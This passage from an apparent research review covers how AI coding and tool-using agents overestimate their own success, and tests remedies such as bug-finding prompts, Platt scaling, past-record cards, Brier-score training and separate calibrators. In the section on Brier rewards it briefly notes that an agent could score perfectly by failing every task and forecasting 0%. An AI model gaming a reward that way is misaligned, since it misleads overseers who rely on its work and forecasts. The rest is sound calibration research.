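| Models state high numbers out of habit | Forecasts stay high whatever the evidence | Mostly on single questions |
| Training rewards confident answers | Changing the reward changes the forecasts | Partly |
| Reviewers look for signs that plausible work is right | Asking for faults lowers forecasts, mainly on failed work | Yes |
| Models prefer their own output | A model rates its own work higher than other models' work | Yes, on 25 tasks |
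| Agents don't know their own record | Past results bring the average forecast close to the success rate | Yes |
| Agents can't see the success criteria | More information about the task or its grading reduces the error | Partly |

Two of these explanations, the search for confirmation and an agent's preference for its own output, apply only to finished work, because an agent that hasn't started has no patch to confirm or prefer. They could make reviews of finished work more overconfident, but they can't explain why every model that Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated its chances on functions it had not begun to write.

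### High numbers and the training behind them

The best evidence that overconfidence is a habit comes from models that answer single questions. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a small group of components inside each model. These components respond to whichever answer the model has chosen, largely regardless of whether it is right. Adjusting only the ten most influential components made the model's stated confidence much better calibrated.

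Models can also express doubt in words. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, reply in words to puzzles whose clues allowed more than one answer. The model stated one answer as fact in only 33 of 239 scored replies (14%) and expressed uncertainty in the rest. Agent researchers nearly always ask for a number instead, so a high forecast may partly reflect how the model uses numbers as well as what it expects.

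Habit can't fully explain the high forecasts, because agents' forecasts vary with the task. All three models that Suvarna and colleagues tested gave lower forecasts on the harder of two sets of command-line tasks, though their forecasts fell by less than their success rates did. Gemini 3 Pro fits the habit explanation better, since its advance forecasts for repository repairs averaged 99%.

This overconfidence could come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn a reward. If training, like most benchmarks, doesn't penalize wrong answers, guessing earns more reward on average than answering "I don't know". The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so training doesn't correct it.

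*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Damani and colleagues in which rewards of this kind worsened calibration by encouraging guessing. *Wired for Overconfidence* cites other research that found training on human preferences can increase overconfidence. These findings make it plausible that training contributes to agents' overconfidence, but they don't show how much.

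### Whose patch is under review

Kaddour and colleagues tested whether models are overconfident because they prefer their own work. GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro each reviewed its own patches and the other model's across 25 tasks. The table gives the average forecasts.

| Reviewer | GPT's patches | Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively. Averaged over the two reviewers, the forecast was about 82% for GPT's patches and 61% for Gemini's. There was little sign of self-preference, as the average forecast was 73% for a model's own patches and 71% for the other model's.

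On the full set of 100 tasks, 35% of GPT's patches passed the tests, compared with 22% of Gemini's, so both reviewers may have responded partly to quality. They were also overconfident in every condition. Even the lowest average estimate, GPT's 51% for Gemini's patches, was far above Gemini's 22% success rate on the full set.

Self-preference therefore can't be the main cause of overconfidence here, although 25 tasks are too few to rule out a preference of several points. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) did find that models rated their own patches as more correct than identical patches attributed to other models. Kaddour and colleagues used separate copies of the model as reviewers, which may have weakened any such effect.

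### Asking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that reviewers usually note what is good about a patch and rarely try to show that it is wrong. To test this, they changed the instructions. A standard reviewer estimates whether the patch is correct, while a bug-finding reviewer explores the code, looks for flaws such as unhandled cases, and reports them before giving a probability.

A repair to OpenLibrary, an online book catalog, illustrates the difference. Search results were supposed to include an identifier for books from Project Runeberg, a digital archive. The agent's one-line patch added the identifier to the list of fields that a search fetches by default. The standard reviewer noted that the code handled other identifiers the same way and gave the patch an 85% chance of success.

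The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further, to get_doc, the function that builds the user's response after the search engine returns its results. This function did not include the new field, so the identifier would be missing from the response even if the search engine returned it. The reviewer gave the patch a 25% chance of success, and the patch failed.

By Bayes' rule, lowering a forecast from 85% to 25% requires evidence 17 times as likely to appear in a failed patch as in a successful one. The missing field could well be that strong, since it would stop the feature from working. But some faults are not visible in the code. In the authentication example, the bug-finding reviewer still gave the failed patch an 85% chance of success, only seven points below the standard reviewer's forecast.

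The next table compares the two prompts across all 100 tasks. The last two columns show how much the bug-finding prompt lowered the average forecast, separately for patches that passed and patches that failed.

| Model | Overconfidence (points) | ECE | AUROC | Drop on successes (points) | Drop on failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 39 → 26 | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.58 → 0.55 | 11 | 12 |
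| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 → 40 | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 5 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34 → 20 | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.64 | 8 | 16 |

Calibration improved for all three models. The share of failed patches that received a forecast of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. But the forecasts were still 20 to 40 points too high, and the models' Brier scores of 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26 were all worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would score.

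The last two columns distinguish two ways the prompt could have helped. It could have lowered every forecast by about the same amount, as in the earlier example of subtracting 36 points from five forecasts. This reduces overconfidence whenever forecasts are too high, but it does not help identify which patches are bad. The prompt could instead have lowered forecasts more for failed patches than for successful ones, which would mean the reviewers had found real faults.

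For GPT, the drops were 11 and 12 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.70). The prompt made GPT more pessimistic without helping it tell good patches from bad ones. For Gemini and Claude, the drop was larger on failures, and AUROC rose. If the prompt had no effect on ranking, differences at least as large as theirs would occur in about 18% and 9% of experiments, respectively. The Gemini and Claude results therefore give some support to the idea that reviewers look for confirmation, but the GPT results do not.

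The improvement may also have come partly from extra work. A bug-finding review took 23.4 steps on average and cost $0.52, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for a standard one. Comparing it with a standard review of the same length would show how much of the improvement comes from the instruction to look for bugs.

### Correcting the numbers with a formula

If a prompt only lowers forecasts, a formula can do the same job more cheaply. One common method, Platt scaling, replaces a forecast c with

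1 / (1 + exp(−(a·c + b)))

and chooses a and b to fit the outcomes of past tasks. The value of b moves all the forecasts up or down, while a controls how much they differ from one another. As long as a is positive, the order of the forecasts stays the same, and so does the AUROC.

Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT's standard reviews and reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. They don't say whether they tested the formula on different tasks from those used to fit it. If they used the same tasks, a low ECE is almost guaranteed. Fitting the formula makes the average corrected forecast equal to the success rate, and because GPT's reviews barely separated good patches from bad ones, nearly all the corrected forecasts would be close to that rate, about 35%.

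New tasks would be a harder test of the formula. If the researchers split the 100 tasks at random into two halves, the success rates of the halves would typically differ by about eight points by chance, and a formula fitted to one half would be wrong by about that much on the other. An error of about 0.08 would still be much smaller than 0.30, so the formula would probably still be more accurate than the bug-finding prompt, even if its error on new tasks were higher than 0.01.

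*Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* shows the same division between level and ranking on the customer-service conversations of tau2-bench. Platt scaling changed the AUROC of agents' stated confidence by only about 0.3 standard errors, but it changed a strictly proper score by about 43 standard errors. Such a correction is very useful for estimating how many of 100 patches will pass, but it doesn't help a user who can review only ten of them choose which ten.

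### Giving the agent its record

Such a formula uses the agent's record, which the agent usually lacks. A model can't learn from a task's description how good it is at such tasks. In the data for *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 25% of 732 attempts at app-based tasks in AppWorld, and Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 80%. If both models had forecast 75% every time, Gemini 2.5 Flash would have been overconfident by 50 percentage points and Gemini 3.5 Flash underconfident by 5.

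*Confidence Comes from Experience* proposes a system that finds similar past tasks and gives the model a short card for each, with a summary of the task, the confidence the model stated, the outcome and a lesson. The model first names any recurring failure and then states its confidence again. The final forecast is the average of this number and a statistical estimate from the same past tasks.

Because the lessons describe what went wrong, they could in principle help a model tell which tasks it will complete, as well as correct its average forecast. In simpler tests, a record of past results mainly corrected the average. Models that learned the outcomes of earlier contracts became more cautious but mostly got little better at telling which contracts they could complete. In MarketBench, a summary of past repairs corrected the average forecast without raising profits.

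### Giving the agent more information about the task

Agents might also be overconfident because they don't know enough about the task or how the grader will judge the result. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* tested how information affects coding agents that had to find and run specialist scientific models, for example to estimate the distances of galaxies from images or predict how RNA molecules fold. The agents received one of four levels of help, ranging from the task description alone to the description plus the name of the right model, instructions for running it and a full recipe for the task.

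In some conditions, the agents had to predict their own scores. The researchers calculated the error by subtracting the actual score from the predicted one and dividing by the gap between the specialist model's score and the score of the agent's language model working alone. A positive error means that the agent overestimated its score. These errors are not comparable with the overconfidence figures in the coding experiments, which are based on predicted probabilities of success.

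Giving agents more information reduced their average overestimate, and the full recipe reduced it most. Keeping their earlier reasoning in context made almost no difference. The smallest of three Qwen models was more overconfident than the two larger ones.

But information also raised the scores. The galaxy task is scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Without extra information, the agents' average scores were between −0.43 and −0.71, depending on the time limit. With the recipe, every completed run scored 0.753. An agent that forecast 0.8 in both cases would therefore cut its average error from more than 1.2 to about 0.05. So the results show that good instructions make forecasts more accurate, but not that they make agents better at judging their own work.

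A stronger intervention gave agents a tool that scored their current answer against the correct solution. On the three tasks where the specialist model was better than the agent's own language model, the average error fell from 0.093 to 0.002 for a medium-sized Qwen model, and from 0.073 to 0.026 for Step-3.7-Flash. The drop is unsurprising because the agent could look up its score before predicting it. Users rarely have the correct solution, but they can often supply a weaker check, such as some of the tests.

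Telling agents to verify their work did not have this effect. The strongest instruction told them not to submit an answer unless their own checks were convincing. It raised the share of runs that compared results with reference data from 19% to only 22%, and about three-quarters of runs checked only the format of the answer. With the scoring tool, the share that made such a comparison roughly tripled, whatever the instructions.

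Overconfidence also depends on the kind of tool an agent uses. Xuan and colleagues found that web search made agents severely overconfident, which they attribute to noise in the retrieved information. Tools that can verify an answer, such as code execution, reduced overconfidence in their study. An agent can become more confident in a wrong answer when it finds a page that seems to support it, but it can't easily interpret a crashed program as success.

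Newer models do not always predict too high. Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception to the general overconfidence and slightly underestimated its scores, with an average error of −0.016 on the same three tasks, compared with 0.092 for the largest Qwen model. Large errors in both directions can still average out to near zero.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of hidden success criteria. The recipe described how to do the task, and the scoring tool revealed the result. A direct test would show a forecaster the hidden tests for a coding task before it reviews the patch, without letting it run them.

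### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Training can change what a model forecasts without any help from the user, but the reward has to favor honest forecasts. One suitable reward is one minus the Brier score, which is the squared error of the forecast. The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that an agent gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of success. An agent with a 20% chance of success averages 0.84 if it forecasts 20%, 0.75 if it forecasts 50%, and 0.35 if it forecasts 90%.

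Some sensible-looking rewards don't work this way. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the same agent would earn 0.68 by forecasting 20% and 0.80 by forecasting 0%. Training would push its forecasts to 0% or 100%.

Hathidara used Brier rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent on the household tasks in ALFWorld. The agent attempted each task six times and forecast its chance of success with every action. The Brier reward depended on how close each forecast was to the attempt's final outcome. With this reward alone, the agent could get a perfect score by failing every task and forecasting 0%, so Hathidara also rewarded success. The agent's success rate stayed at about 20%.

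Each of the four versions of the reward added a term that either drew forecasts away from 0 and 100% or encouraged them to vary. Two versions also gave successes and failures equal weight. The control agent received rewards for success and for writing its forecast in the right format, but not for the forecast's accuracy.

| Measure | Untrained | Control | Four calibration rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
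| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.429 | 0.053–0.115 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.044–0.054 |
| Pooled AUROC, first step | 0.562 | 0.568 | 0.642–0.700 |
| Pooled AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Within-task AUROC, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.571 | 0.585–0.661 |

Much of the improvement in ECE came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. The average forecast fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts run much longer. A constant forecast of 5.7% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents' Brier scores were only as good as that or slightly better.

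The first three steps are a fairer test, since nearly every attempt reaches them. Of these steps, 20.1% belonged to successful attempts, so a constant forecast of 20.1% would have a Brier score of 0.161. The trained agents did better, scoring between 0.137 and 0.157, so their forecasts contained some information beyond the success rate. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest forecasts, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49% before training.

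The gain came from recognizing hard tasks sooner. Before training, the agent could rank tasks by difficulty only after some feedback from the environment, while the trained agents could do so at their first step. They did not become measurably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Hathidara had chosen this ability, measured by within-task AUROC, as the main outcome in advance, and no version of the reward met the criterion. Training also did not help a user pick the better half of the tasks using forecasts from the first three steps, because the untrained agent's forecasts already worked well for this.

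In TextWorld, a set of text-adventure games, by contrast, within-task AUROC rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three, but there was no gain over whole attempts. Every attempt at a game starts from the same situation, so the first-step gain must come from the agent's choice of first action, which it makes just before stating its forecast. The agent's success rate also rose, from 14.6% to 26.2%. Each version of the training ran only once, so some of the differences between versions and environments may be due to chance.

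A second experiment trained the agent on recorded attempts instead of live ones. On WebShop, a simulated online store, six ways of scoring the forecasts, including one based on the plain distance between forecast and outcome, gave AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.882, so a poor reward can still produce a good ranking. In the main comparison, though, a formula using only the step number and the length of the output ranked steps better than the trained forecasts in ALFWorld and TextWorld, and worse only in WebShop.

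The control agent is also a small test of whether rewarding success makes agents overconfident. Its ECE rose by only 0.010. But training lasted just 120 rounds and started with an agent that was already overconfident, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the far longer training that produced the original model.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* reports that combining the two kinds of reward may teach an agent to state the same uninformative confidence every time if the rewards for correct and incorrect attempts overlap. The paper's training method keeps every reward for a correct attempt above every reward for an incorrect one, which improved both calibration and failure detection in tool-using agents.

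### Training a model to hand over questions

A forecast is often used to decide whether to attempt a task, and a model can learn to make that decision directly. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose, before attempting an answer, between solving a question themselves and delegating it to a stronger model. The mathematics and science questions each needed only a single answer, so the experiment did not involve agents working over many steps.

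The researchers sampled five answers per question to find out what each model could solve. They counted a mathematics question as solvable if at least one answer was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. They then compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to reproduce the correct decision, sometimes with a written explanation. Reinforcement learning let the model write its own reasoning and rewarded it when the decision was correct.

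This kind of training can damage the ability the model is supposed to assess. Models fine-tuned to output only the decision kept, on average, 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. The researchers therefore retested every model after training and graded its decisions against what it could solve at that point. Reinforcement learning left performance almost unchanged.

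Their main measure, Macro-F1, gives equal weight to the two kinds of decision, so a model that accepts everything scores poorly even if it can solve most questions. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's score from 0.51 to 0.80 in mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.64 in science. When the trained model passed questions to a much larger one, the pair answered 80% of the mathematics questions correctly, compared with 72% when it passed on the same number at random.

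Much of the gain in mathematics came from recognizing which of three benchmarks a question belonged to, since the benchmarks differed greatly in difficulty. When Yang and colleagues shuffled each model's decisions within each benchmark, the scores fell by only 3 to 10 points. For Qwen3-4B, that means at least two-thirds of the improvement would remain even if the model could not distinguish between questions in the same benchmark. The rest reflects an ability to judge individual questions.

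The skill transferred unevenly. Qwen3-4B trained on science scored 0.78 in mathematics, nearly as high as the version trained on mathematics, but the version trained on mathematics scored only 0.51 in science. On 722 Python problems, the untrained models chose to solve every problem themselves, although a single attempt succeeded only 56% to 68% of the time. After training on mathematics or science, they still chose to solve 83% to 92% of the problems, but their Macro-F1 rose from about 0.4 to between 0.57 and 0.64.

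Yang and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned about their own abilities or only about difficulty in general. On the Python problems, each model's decisions followed its own success rate more closely than that of a different model, OLMoE. The decisions were also better than those of a rule that delegated the problems that were hardest for OLMoE. This is evidence of some self-knowledge, but a single comparison model is an imperfect measure of general difficulty, because a problem that is hard for OLMoE may be easy for most models as strong as Qwen.

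### Letting a separate program judge the attempt

A separate program can make the forecast instead of the agent. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* describes a small one, called a calibrator, that estimates whether a completed attempt succeeded. It uses the probabilities that the language model assigned to each token as it wrote. From these it calculates 48 features, such as how certain the model was at the first and last steps, how much its certainty varied within a step, and how many steps it took. The final estimate comes from a weighted sum of these features, with the weights fitted to past successes and failures.

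The researchers tested the calibrator on agents that used tools to answer questions. The table compares it with the agents' stated confidence on three question sets, ranging from simple facts to the expert-level problems of Humanity's Last Exam. The figures are for a version of the calibrator that selects only the most useful features.

| Questions | ECE, stated | ECE, calibrator | AUROC, stated | AUROC, calibrator |
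|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the calibrator removed nearly all of the calibration error but ranked attempts only slightly better, so most of the gain there came from correcting the overall level of confidence. On the other two sets, the features also improved the ranking by about 0.1, which a formula applied to the stated confidence could not do.

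The calibrator transfers poorly between some kinds of question, again because the overall level of its forecasts is wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a version trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, had an ECE of 0.504, compared with 0.031 for a version trained on the exam itself. The two ranked the attempts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.645 and 0.644, but the transferred version's estimated chances of success were far from the true rate. A few dozen graded attempts at the new questions could correct much of that error. Transfer from SimpleQA to GPQA worsened both measures, with an ECE of 0.304 instead of 0.102 and an AUROC of 0.629 instead of 0.706.

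Training on a wider range of questions reduced calibration error. The researchers trained a calibrator on seven combined datasets and tested it on GAIA, a collection of assistant tasks that require planning and tools. Its ECE was 0.118, lower than the 0.142 of a calibrator trained on GAIA itself. But its AUROC was worse, at 0.647 compared with 0.686, and its Brier score of 0.245 was barely better than the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast.

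The method also needs graded attempts to learn from and the model's token probabilities, which some providers don't supply. As tested, it judges an attempt only after the agent has finished, so it can help a user decide whether to accept the work but not whether to start it.
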